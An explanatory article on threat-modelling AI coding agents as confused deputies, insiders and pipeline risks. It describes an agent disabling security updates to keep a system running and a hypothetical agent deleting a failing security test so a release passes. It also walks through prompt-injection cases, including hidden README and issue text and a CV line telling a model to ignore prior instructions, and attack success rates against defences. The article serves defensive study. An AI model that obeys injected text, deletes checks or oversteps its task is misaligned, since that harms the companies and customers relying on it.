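# Threat models for AI agents in software security: insider, confused deputy and pipeline risk

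## What is a threat model, and what does it have to cover for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and credentials, so that its output causes actions. Software companies use agents to sort bug reports, write patches, run tests and prepare releases. An agent doing this work reads text from strangers while holding credentials for systems the company depends on. Security engineers describe what can go wrong in terms of three older problems. Some treat the agent as a confused deputy, a program that has more authority than its requester and is tricked into using that authority for the requester. Others treat it as an insider, which in security means anyone or anything with legitimate access whose use of it harms the organisation, by intent, by mistake or through manipulation. The agent is also part of the software pipeline, which runs from source code and dependencies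 (outside packages that a program relies on) through review, build and release to installation on a customer's machine.

Each of these analogies can start a threat model, which is an explicit description of what needs protection, who or what could harm it and how, and what the defenders trust without checking.

### How threat modelling works

*Overview of Threat Modeling* (2025), a University of Wisconsin course chapter, opens with an everyday example of threat modeling. A traveller who lives 150 miles from Chicago's O'Hare airport has an evening flight. Traffic, roadworks, a flat tyre or a long security queue could each make her late, so she leaves five hours early. Five hours would not be enough if everything went wrong on the same trip, but she judges that unlikely and does not want to waste the day at the gate.

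For software, the same chapter adopts four questions from Adam Shostack, a threat modeling specialist: what is the team working on, what can go wrong, what will the team do about it, and did it do a good enough job? The first answer is usually a diagram of the system's parts and the data that flows between them. The second is a list of threats, which the team ranks by risk (likelihood multiplied by impact). Rank alone does not determine what to fix, because an easy, safe fix for a small risk is often worth making, while an elaborate fix for a larger one may introduce new bugs and slow the system down.

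Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* defines an asset as something of value in the system that needs protection, such as a password, a payment, customers' trust or, where people develop software, the integrity of the software supply chain. An adversary is whoever might attack the asset. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, uses "entry points" to mean the places where a potential attacker could interact with an application. A trust boundary separates areas of the system with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network. Defenders may need to check or block data that crosses a trust boundary.

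A threat model's assumptions deserve more attention than they get, because they determine where a team spends its money. Microsoft gives typical examples, such as that open-source dependencies contain no malicious code and that all authenticated users mean well. A team that accepts the first has no reason to pay for inspecting its dependencies, and one that accepts the second has little reason to watch its own staff. Either assumption may be sensible for a small internal tool and reckless for a bank. Writing assumptions down lets people challenge them and work out what happens if they are false.

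### The parts of an agent

NIST, the US national standards institute, defines an AI agent system in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) as one or more generative AI models together with "scaffolding", the surrounding software that lets a model use tools. Cyber security agencies from five countries give a more detailed list of parts in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*: the model, external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. For a threat model, it helps to count credentials separately too, since attackers most often want those.

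The model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and whatever the tools have fetched, such as a web page, a file or an email, as one sequence of text. It cannot reliably tell which sentences are instructions and which are only material to work on. This makes prompt injection possible, where the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction. The attacker can type that text to the agent (direct injection) or leave it somewhere for the agent to retrieve (indirect injection).

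*SoK*, a survey of attacks on agents (Dehghantanha, 2026), gives an example of the indirect form. A user asks a coding assistant to find a popular Python project and set it up. The assistant picks a project, copies it and reads its README, the file that explains how to install the software. An attacker has added a line to the file telling the AI to download and run a program. If the assistant includes this instruction in its plan, it runs the attacker's program on the user's machine. The user did not ask for this and may never have opened the file.

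Tools let the model act. When the model's output contains a request to run a command or change a file, the scaffolding carries it out. Many of these actions need credentials, and a coding agent on a developer's machine can reach many of them. *Mozilla warns of indirect prompt injection risk in AI coding agents* (Help Net Security, 2026) lists environment variables, API keys and local configuration files. Memory holds notes and results between steps, and in some systems between sessions, so a bad instruction can remain after the task that introduced it has ended.

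Dehghantanha describes the loop that joins these parts as a cycle of planning, selecting a tool, executing and updating the state, which repeats until the agent meets its goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue. Each result becomes input for the next step, so a sentence the agent reads can shape a command several steps later without a person looking at anything in between.

This design has two trust boundaries. Outside text crosses the first when it enters the model's input, and the model's output crosses the second when the scaffolding executes it. Dehghantanha treats the model as an untrusted generator of code whose output needs validation before it runs, but also places the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) among the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system. Defenders therefore have to protect the model from tampering even though they cannot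 rely on its output.

Developers try to stop prompt injection by training models to prefer real instructions, marking passages as data, and running detectors over incoming text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) regards these defences as an overlay on a technology that, according to its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, "inherently does not distinguish" between instruction and data. The NCSC's practical advice, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, is to reduce the risk and the impact instead of hoping for a fix, and to consider leaving language models out of any system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A team that assumes some injections will get through has to spend on limiting what the agent can do afterwards, instead of relying on a filter to catch every one.

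### Principal, authority and least privilege

NIST's request drew replies from companies and researchers, including the AI company Perplexity. In Perplexity's reply, *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents change core assumptions about the separation of code from data, the boundaries of authority and the predictability of execution. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that respondents still widely agreed that the fundamental principles of cyber security are relevant, though they need adapting. Several of those principles use terms that long predate language models.

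A principal is a person, program or agent to which a system grants permissions and attributes actions. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, call it "the unit of accountability". If an agent works under a developer's account, the system treats the agent and the developer as one principal, and nobody can tell from its logs which of them deleted a file. The five countries' agencies recommend that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys.

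Authority is everything a principal can cause to happen with the permissions it holds, whereas a permission covers only what a program may do directly. The difference matters a good deal for agents. Nicol, Karp and Miller (2026) discuss a simple case on a mailing list, in which somebody has permission to call a service that updates a database in response. The caller has authority over that update without any permission on the database itself. Miller and Shapiro draw the general lesson in *Paradigm Regained* that nobody can determine a program's authority from its list of permissions alone, because it also depends on how the other programs it can talk to will behave.

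Least privilege means granting only the permissions the current task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder give three reasons for it: it limits the damage from an accident or error, leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege, and shows where to put internal barriers. Miller and Shapiro point out that the principle could mean either least permission or least authority. The two differ enormously, because an agent with few permissions can still affect a great deal.

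### An example: the repository agent

A hypothetical company publishes a software library in a public repository and keeps other code in a private one. Anyone with an account can open an issue, a public note that reports a bug or asks for a feature. When a new issue arrives, an agent reads it, searches both repositories for the cause, writes a fix and runs the tests. The agent holds a token (a long string used as a credential) that lets it read the private code and write to branches of the public repository. A branch is a working copy of the code, where a change waits until a maintainer accepts it into the main version.

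The agent runs inside the company's build system, the machines that test and package the code. The same system signs each new version with a release key, and customers' computers accept an update only if it carries that signature. Nobody gave the agent permission to use the release key, but its authority extends to the key because it can write to branches, and the build system runs whatever script a branch contains on machines where the script can reach the key.

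SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that researchers at Novee Security showed that instructions in public issues could subvert coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The results could include stolen credentials and altered repositories. The vendors have issued fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories.

The company's assets include the private code, the agent's token, the release key, and the integrity of both the public code and what customers install. They also include the build machines, whose computing time costs money, and the logs, which are needed to reconstruct an incident. There are more entry points than a first look suggests. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan highlight tool servers, which connect an agent to outside services, and rules files, which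 hold standing guidance for the agent.

| Entry point | Who controls what arrives there | How it affects the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and comments | Anyone with an account | The agent reads them as a description of its task |
| Code, README files and rules files | Employees and outside contributors | The agent reads them while it works; rules files steer whole sessions |
| Dependencies | Maintainers elsewhere | The agent installs them and runs their code during tests |
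| Tool servers | Their operators | Their responses join the model's input |
| Memory and leftover files | Earlier runs of the agent | Old text returns as new input |
| The model and its scaffolding | Suppliers | An update can change how the agent behaves |

A useful entry in the threat model is specific. Microsoft wants each one to name the actor, the preconditions, the action and the consequences. For the repository agent, an entry might describe a stranger with a free account who opens an issue while the agent is handling new issues without human approval. The issue's text directs the agent to copy a private file into a public branch. The company loses the secrecy of its code, and anyone who finds a password in the file can use it for further attacks.

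Dehghantanha lists five classes of adversary: an outside attacker, a provider of malicious content, a supply-chain attacker, a human insider or developer, and a compromised outside service. The list does not include the agent's own model. NIST does account for the model, since its three groups of risk are hostile data, models with deliberate backdoors, and uncompromised models whose behaviour threatens security anyway. An agent in the last group can do harm without any attacker, so a threat model that begins by listing attackers may miss it.

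### Three questions about one agent

Suppose the private file turns up in a public branch. A team that thinks of the agent as a confused deputy asks whose authority was used to read it. The stranger could not read the file, but the agent could, and its token worked the same way whether a maintainer or a stranger had prompted the request (security engineers call this ambient authority). The team therefore focuses on the link between the source of a request and the agent's permissions while handling it. For example, it might limit the agent's token to public code whenever a task begins with a public issue.

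A team that treats the agent as an insider considers what a trusted actor might do with its access, so the stranger's issue matters less. The agent may have copied the file because a failing test needed it, without any injection. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a comparable case, in which an agent tasked with maximising a system's uptime disables security updates to avoid reboots. Whatever the cause, the team wants a record of what the agent did, an alert when it does something unusual, a second approval for serious actions and a quick way to withdraw its access.

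A team concerned with the pipeline asks what others will install because of this agent. It would worry little about the leaked file, unless the file contains something that helps an attacker alter a release. It would worry far more about two changed lines in a build script, since every customer who updates could receive the result. The team would rely on code review and provenance (verifiable evidence of which source, process and identity produced a piece of software), and it would want the release key on a machine that the agent's scripts cannot reach.

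The framings overlap, and practitioners mix them. *RoguePilot Flaw in GitHub Codespaces Enabled Copilot to Leak GITHUB_TOKEN* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a flaw, since patched, in which hidden text in an issue could make a coding assistant leak a privileged token, giving an attacker control of a repository. Orca Security described the flaw as both indirect prompt injection and an AI-mediated supply chain attack. The five countries' agencies use all three ideas in a single document. They label one scenario a confused deputy, warn that an attacker can exploit a compromised agent as an insider threat, and also give advice on third-party components.

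Some controls help under every framing. Moving the release key out of the agent's reach limits what an outsider can do through the agent, what a misbehaving agent can damage, and what customers might wrongly install. But most teams can't afford every control, so the framing they start from affects which ones they choose. A company that spends its whole budget on narrower tokens may have nobody watching when the agent makes a mistake on its own. Even with excellent logs, a poisoned package can reach customers before anyone reads the logs. A company can also sign and verify every release and still leak its private code through a public branch.

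## When is an AI agent a confused deputy?

The term "confused deputy" comes from a story about a compiler that wiped out a company's billing records. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy calls it a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

### The compiler and the billing file

The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. Customers ran it by typing (SYSX)FORT and could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler collect statistics on which language features people used and store them in a file called (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, they gave the compiler its own permission, a "home files license", to write to files in its home directory.

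The billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system in a request to open the file for writing. Because the compiler had its licence, the operating system opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

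The customer named the file, and the compiler opened it using its own permission. It is hard to say which step was wrong, because customers were supposed to choose where their output went, and the operating system correctly applied a rule that let the compiler write in this directory. Hardy rejects each of the obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write in other people's directories, but customers had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse any name in SYSX, but somebody with proper access to SYSX might want output there. If it refused only (SYSX)BILL, someone would have to modify the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared.

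He argues that the code for writing debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody granted the licence, even though nobody had changed the code. To foresee the problem, the person granting the licence would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file. Companies make the same sort of change today whenever they connect an agent to another tool.

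### Ambient authority and the capability token

The compiler ran with authority from both the licence and the customer, whose permissions came with the command to run the program. In Hardy's phrase, it "serves two masters". It was meant to use the licence for statistics and the customer's permissions for debugging output, but it had no way to specify which one a request relied on, so the operating system granted any request that either one covered.

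This is ambient authority, meaning that a program only has to specify a resource and an action to use the permissions it holds. The repository agent's token also carries this kind of authority. Most computers still work this way. A program on Windows or Unix normally runs with all the permissions of the person who started it, so a coding agent launched from a developer's terminal can by default read whatever the developer can. Web browsers have the same weakness when they attach a user's login to a request that a hostile page triggered, which is the basis of cross-site request forgery.

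Access-control lists, which record who may do what with a particular file, don't solve the confused deputy problem. Hardy leaves showing this as an exercise for the reader, with the hint that the statistics file needs protection too. Suppose every file in SYSX has its own list, and the compiler is on the list for (SYSX)STAT but not on the one for (SYSX)BILL. The bills are now safe, but a customer can still ruin the statistics by naming (SYSX)STAT as the output file. The compiler has to be on that file's list to do its job, and the list contains nothing about why the compiler is writing. Requiring both the compiler and the customer to be on the list doesn't work either, because the compiler could then record statistics only for customers who were themselves allowed to write to the statistics file, which is the access the list was supposed to deny them.

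Tymshare's engineers tried adding a system call that let a program "switch hats", so the compiler could explicitly use the customer's authority for a request. A request to overwrite the bills would then have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and there were other kinds of authority besides access to files. The last time Hardy wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

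He settled on the capability token, an unforgeable reference that names a resource and grants specific rights to it. Whoever installs the compiler gives it a token for the statistics file, and the customer gives it another for the file where the debugging output should go. The compiler writes statistics through the first token and debugging output through the second, and it never looks up a name. A customer who cannot write to the billing file has no token for it to hand over, and typing "(SYSX)BILL" has no effect. Unix file descriptors are a partial version of this. One program can open a file with its own permissions and pass the open file to another, which can use it without having permission to open it.

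Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, reject the common beliefs that access-control lists and capability-token systems are formally equivalent and that access granted through a capability token cannot be revoked. The second point should matter to anyone thinking of giving a token to an agent. Retrofitting is a more serious difficulty. Nearly every agent today runs on a traditional system, and Hardy reports that adding capability tokens to traditional mechanisms sometimes brought more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages.

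### A stranger's issue and the agent's token

The repository agent holds one token for both the private and the public code, and a stranger files an issue telling it to copy a private file into a public branch. This has almost the same structure as Hardy's confused deputy example.

| | Hardy's compiler | The repository agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the request | A customer | A stranger with a free account |
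| What the request supplies | The name of a file | Text naming an action and a file |
| What the deputy holds | A licence to write in SYSX | A token for both repositories |
| What the system checks | Whether the compiler may write there | Whether the token is valid for each step |
| Who decides what the deputy does | Programmers, in advance | The model, as it runs |

The code-hosting service receives two permitted requests from the agent, a read and a write, and has no record that a stranger asked for them. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, entry 441 in the public CWE catalogue of software weaknesses, defines the flaw as a product forwarding a request without sufficiently preserving its original source, so that the product appears to be the source.

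An agent is a confused deputy when someone who lacks a permission can get the agent to use it for them, and nothing between the request and the action takes account of who asked. Some prompt injections don't meet this definition. If an agent only summarises public issues, and has no tools or private data, the same hidden text can make it write a misleading summary, but the stranger gains no authority. *From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, also lists the two separately, with prompt injection among the attacks on an agent's reasoning and confused-deputy attacks among the threats that arise once it can act.

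An agent can also be a confused deputy without any injection. The guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published in May 2026 describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad write access to company devices. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch everywhere and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, even though the employee was not entitled to have the logs deleted.

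The same guidance uses the term "confused deputy" for a longer scenario about procurement. An organisation lets an agent handle purchase approvals and correspondence with suppliers. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses crafted requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every action in them.

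According to the guidance, the attacker "inherits" the agent's privileges. In Hardy's terms, the agent keeps its privileges and the attacker gets it to use them on the attacker's behalf. This difference affects recovery, because there may be no stolen password to cancel or intruder's account to close. Cancelling the agent's credentials stops the payments, but it also stops all of the organisation's other purchasing.

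### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Many security engineers first learn about prompt injection as a relative of SQL injection, an older attack on websites that use a database. SQL is the language of database commands. A carelessly written website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into a search box can make the database run it. In both attacks, the system treats data as an instruction.

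In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the NCSC, calls the comparison between the two attacks dangerous. His argument is based on how developers dealt with SQL injection. They use parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database engine never interprets the text as part of the command, however cleverly it is written.

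His example of the newer problem is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The model has no separate channel that carries only data, because it predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from everything in its input. David C concludes that, unlike SQL injection, this problem may never have a complete fix.

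Nothing in a model that only predicts tokens guarantees that it will keep instructions separate from data. Enough training can still make it extremely unlikely to obey a sentence in a CV, but reasoning from first principles doesn't show how unlikely.

David C proposes treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can repair a classical confused deputy, as Hardy's capability tokens repaired the compiler, but he thinks a language model's confusion is permanent. Designers should therefore assume that an injection could do anything an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Protection should come mainly from deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do whatever the model outputs. He is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, since attackers can reword an attack in endless ways, and of any product whose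 maker claims to "stop" prompt injection.

His worry comes partly from the history of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites and few of those sites had defences. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. Companies are now building language models into most of their applications, and there is no equivalent of the parameterised query for them to adopt.

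### Choosing the action as well as the target

The analogy with Hardy's compiler is weakest in the last row of the table, because the compiler followed fixed code. A customer could choose where the debugging output went but could not get the compiler to delete a directory or email the statistics to a competitor. Its programmers had already decided what it would do and which authority it should use for each purpose. The compiler only lacked a way to specify this to the operating system, which capability tokens provided.

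An agent chooses both the action and the target while it runs, partly on the basis of text that strangers wrote. Suppose the company replaces the repository agent's single credential with two capability tokens, one for reading the private repository and one for writing to public branches. The agent needs both, because bugs in the public library are sometimes caused by the private code. When the stranger's issue arrives, the agent reads the private file with the first token and writes it to the public branch with the second, and every check passes. The tokens usefully confine the agent to those two repositories, but they don't control whose wishes it carries out there, because the agent itself matches tokens to purposes and an attacker can influence how it does so.

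Some designs are meant to close this gap from outside the model. The NCSC post recommends reducing an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, and the CaMeL system controls which data can flow into which action.

There is some evidence that prompt injection succeeds more often when the user leaves more of the task for outside content to decide. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, by how much the user left open. In some tasks the user specified everything, such as a change of address with the new address given in full. In others the user fixed the action but left the details to a document ("Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt"). In a few the user left the action open too, for instance by telling the agent to do all the tasks on a to-do list at a web address. With GPT-4o-mini as the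 agent and no defence, a fixed, well-known injection succeeded in 43.3% of cases where the user had specified everything, 63.9% where the details were open, and 87.5% where the action was open.

Hardy's compiler resembles the agent paying the bill, because outside input could change the target but not the action. A repository agent told to "handle new issues" is more like the agent working through the to-do list. GPT-4o-mini is small and old, so the absolute numbers mean little for a current model, and the groups of tasks may differ in other ways. But Ma and colleagues found the same ordering with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their explanation is plausible. When a user has asked the agent to do whatever a document contains, an injected task can look like another item on the list, so a filter trained to spot suspicious instructions has little to detect.

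### How well the defences hold

Until late 2025, most papers on defences against prompt injection tested them on a fixed collection of known attacks and reported that almost none got through. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 such defences using attacks that adapted to each one. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the defences were aimed at jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden material out of a model, and the rest at prompt injection.

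Each automated attack ran in a loop that generated text, tested it on the defended system, and used the response to generate something better. Depending on the defence, the text came from gradient calculations on the model's internals, a second model trained by reinforcement learning, or a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising candidates. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants.

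Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Spotlighting, which marks off parts of the prompt with special delimiters, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, had let through as little as 1% of the fixed attacks. The automated search succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a classifier that screens incoming text, did better than the other filters but still failed 71% of the time. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

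One of the successful injections illustrates the deputy's position. The user had asked for a calendar change, and the injected text was a note about company policy. It said that staff must log every rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain tracking file, and it gave the file's number. The note contained no command to ignore anything. An agent that knew nothing about the company's policies had no obvious reason to doubt it, and there was no obvious basis for the detector to flag it.

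Nasr and colleagues tested whether attackers with plenty of computing power could break each defence. For the filters, the search even had access to the detector's confidence score. Their percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often an ordinary attack on an ordinary company would work. Ma and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who learns only whether an injection succeeded and gets six rounds of revision. Against PIGuard with GPT-4o-mini, success rose from zero with the fixed attack to 28%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, it rose only to 4.6%. The Gemini result is far below 71%, though the two experiments differ in too many respects for a direct comparison.

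Defences that restrict the agent's actions worked better in the same tests than those that judge the text it reads. Three of them (Progent, DRIFT and ROPE) kept the attack success rate to 11% or less, even on tasks where the user had left the action open. However, these defences also made agents less useful. With DRIFT in place, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 45.6% of ordinary tasks, down from 70.2%. Progent and ROPE reduced completion by at most seven percentage points. CaMeL protected best overall but reduced usefulness the most on four of the five models.

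The models have also improved. In a November 2026 Google DeepMind report, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues note that attacks devised by people in a large public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time when replayed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. A year earlier, human attackers had beaten every system tested. But the rest of the report gives reason to doubt that training is solving the problem.

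The DeepMind team then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents in eight teams that shared notes and a leaderboard of their best attempts. In each of 100 invented scenarios, the attacker had to make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one, a model books a tutoring session, and text in the booking system's reply is meant to make it record vital signs in a health app. An attack counted only if the model called the right tool with nearly every detail correct. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted in 87% of scenarios when the attackers had 150 tries and in 66% when they had the full 320. With 320 tries, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted in 10%, and three leading open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted in 1%.

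The set-up makes the results look worse than they would in a real deployment. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs around its Gemini models. They also chose harmless goals, so that they could test whether a model sticks to the user's instructions separately from whether it recognises danger. A model that will log a stranger's heart rate might still refuse to leak a private key. In a smaller test with the surrounding defences on, a version of their attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash within 25 tries.

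The effect of the attacker's strength should worry defenders most. Weaker Gemini models had almost no success against Gemini 4 Argon in 150 tries, but when Argon was the attacker, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios. An agent that resists this year's attackers may not resist better models once those are cheap to rent. An attacker can also practise in private on a copy of the same model and then open a single issue, although the practice will be imperfect unless the attacker knows exactly how the company has set up its agent.

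The 2026 results weaken the claim that every defence collapses, but the NCSC's main point still holds. Leading models are much harder to inject than they were in 2025. However, a permission check that let an unauthorised user through in one scenario out of a hundred would count as broken, and on DeepMind's figures a determined attacker succeeds far more often than that against every model tested. The DeepMind team advises against relying on hardened models alone.

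### Harm without a manipulator

The confused deputy framing applies when one party has authority and another uses it. An agent can also go wrong without a second party. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut that meets its stated goal but defeats the purpose, and about agents that misread an ambiguous request.

Suppose a maintainer asks the repository agent to get the tests passing before tomorrow's release. One test fails because of a real security bug. The agent deletes the test, the remaining tests pass, and the company ships the bug. The agent is not a confused deputy here, because the maintainer was entitled to make the request, the agent used its authority on the maintainer's behalf, and the task involved no text from outsiders. A team that searched the issues for hidden instructions would find none. Tying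 the agent's permissions to the requester would not have helped, because the maintainer is allowed to delete tests. A narrower token would have helped only if the company was willing to have an agent that can fix code but cannot edit its tests.

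## Which permissions limit the damage a confused agent can do?

Some injections will get through because models do not reliably separate instructions from data, but a company can limit what a successful one achieves. The simplest proposal, which David C quotes in the NCSC post, came from a conversation on X between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection". Under this proposal, a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it is processing. An agent reading email from random outsiders should therefore not have access to privileged tools, since nobody would give those outsiders that access.

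### The privilege-drop rule as an intersection

An agent rarely reads text from only one party. When a maintainer asks the repository agent to look into an issue, the agent's context holds the maintainer's request and the stranger's report together. Set notation shows what the rule implies in that case. (The formula is the author's formalisation. David C gives the rule only in words.)

effective rights = A ∩ P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

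One way to limit the damage is to let the agent use only the rights that the company granted it and that every party whose text is in its context also has. Text from a new party can then remove rights but never add any, and the agent regains lost rights only by starting again with an empty context.

Suppose the repository agent can also comment on issues.

| Right | Agent | Maintainer | Stranger | Left once the agent has read the issue |
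|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read public code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Comment on issues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read private code | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Write to public branches | Yes | Yes | No | No |

The agent has all four rights until it opens the issue. After that, it can only read public code and post comments. The hidden instruction to copy a private file into a public branch then fails even if the model tries to follow it, because the agent can neither read the file nor write to the branch.

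The agent also can't do most of its job. It can't search the private code, where some of the library's bugs start, or push a fix, but it can look for the bug in public code and describe a fix in a comment. Code-hosting services generally let anyone copy a public repository to their own account and propose a change from there, so the company could give the agent an outsider's account. Maintainers would then treat its patches as they treat those from any other outsider.

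Under the privilege-drop rule, Hardy's compiler could not have recorded its statistics, because its customers had no access to the statistics file. A deputy is useful because it has authority its requester lacks, and the rule removes that authority. Most of the more elaborate designs are meant to restore some of it to the deputy without giving it to whoever wrote the text the agent reads.

The formula also has a gap. Suppose the agent reads a private file while its context holds only the maintainer's request, and then opens the issue. Its rights shrink, but the private file is still in the context, and the agent can publish it in a comment. The check allows this because strangers may comment. To close the gap, the company needs either a fresh context for each issue or a separate record of who may see each piece of data.

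Deciding who counts as a party is hard because a public library may contain lines from hundreds of outside contributors. If each of them counts, the agent loses its write access as soon as it opens the code. The practical answer is to treat a maintainer who accepted a contribution as having vouched for it, but how safe this is depends on how carefully the maintainer reviewed it.

### Two coarser rules

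Few teams can list the rights of everybody whose words reach an agent. Two popular rules of thumb need much less information.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can trick an agent with all three into fetching the data and sending it out. His examples include GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to GitHub. Through that one tool, an agent could read public issues filed by an attacker, open private repositories and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed what it found. The repository agent is in almost exactly this situation. Some forms of external communication are easy to overlook, since an agent can leak data by loading an image from a web address or offering the user a link to click.

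Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) similarly says that, within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, has access to sensitive systems or private data, and can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should be supervised, such as through a person's approval. Because the third property includes any change of state, the rule also covers an agent that an attacker tricks into deleting a database. Willison's trifecta doesn't cover this attack because no data leaves the company.

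The repository agent has all three properties, so the company would have to remove one. It could let the agent read only issues that employees wrote, restrict it to public code, or have it write drafts that a maintainer publishes. Meta's example of an internal coding agent restricts input by filtering the data entering the context according to who wrote it. Meta also allows an agent to change its configuration mid-session. It might start by browsing the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system.

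Both rules are crude because they treat all outsiders alike and all private data as equally secret, but a developer can apply them in an afternoon without special software. The danger is that a team will misclassify an agent's access. Suppose the company restricts the repository agent to public code. The agent still reads strangers' text and changes state, but it appears to comply with Meta's rule because its permissions include no sensitive access. However, its authority still extends to the release key through the build system, and a team that checks only permissions will miss this. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege, and that complying with it does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges.

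### How CaMeL works

Rules of this kind usually remove an ability for a whole session. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, instead checks whether to allow each tool call.

DeepMind's CaMeL design builds on Willison's earlier proposal, the dual LLM pattern. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never sees outside text, while a quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes a flaw that the DeepMind team found in his pattern. In the example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to look up the address and send the document. But an attacker who can put text in the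 notes can make the quarantined model return a different address, so the assistant sends the document to the attacker even though it follows the plan.

CaMeL adds a record of where each value came from:

1. The privileged model receives only the user's trusted request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. When the program needs a fact from outside text, the quarantined model extracts it and returns it in a specified format, such as an email address.
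3. A custom interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its sources and with who may read it. Values computed from other values inherit their tags.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary code compares the tags with a policy. The policy might allow email only to trusted addresses, and otherwise have the interpreter ask the user.

The CaMeL paper calls these tags "capabilities", but they describe data and do not open anything, so they are different from Hardy's capability tokens.

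Suppose a maintainer asks the repository agent to fix the bug reported in issue 212 and put the fix in a public branch. The privileged model might write this program:

```
issue = get_issue(212)
file  = ask_quarantined("Which file causes the bug?", issue)
code  = read_file(file)
patch = ask_quarantined("Write a fix for the bug", issue, code)
write_public_branch("fix-212", patch)
```

The issue contains a hidden instruction to publish a private file of passwords. The privileged model wrote the program before the agent fetched the issue, so the instruction cannot add a line to it. The quarantined model reads the issue, follows the instruction and returns the location of the password file. The company's policy allows the agent to read private code, so the third line runs, and the interpreter tags the result as employees-only. On the fourth line, the quarantined model copies the passwords into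 the "patch", which inherits the tag. The last line would publish the patch. The policy permits that only for data that anyone may read, so the interpreter blocks the call or asks the maintainer, and the passwords remain private.

However, the interpreter blocks legitimate fixes that draw on private code too, because they carry the same tag as the passwords. Attackers can also use hidden text to request a subtle security hole in public code. That patch contains nothing secret, so it passes every check. The company could forbid patches that depend on a stranger's text, but then the agent could not fix bugs that strangers report, so somebody still has to check that the code is good.

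### What CaMeL costs

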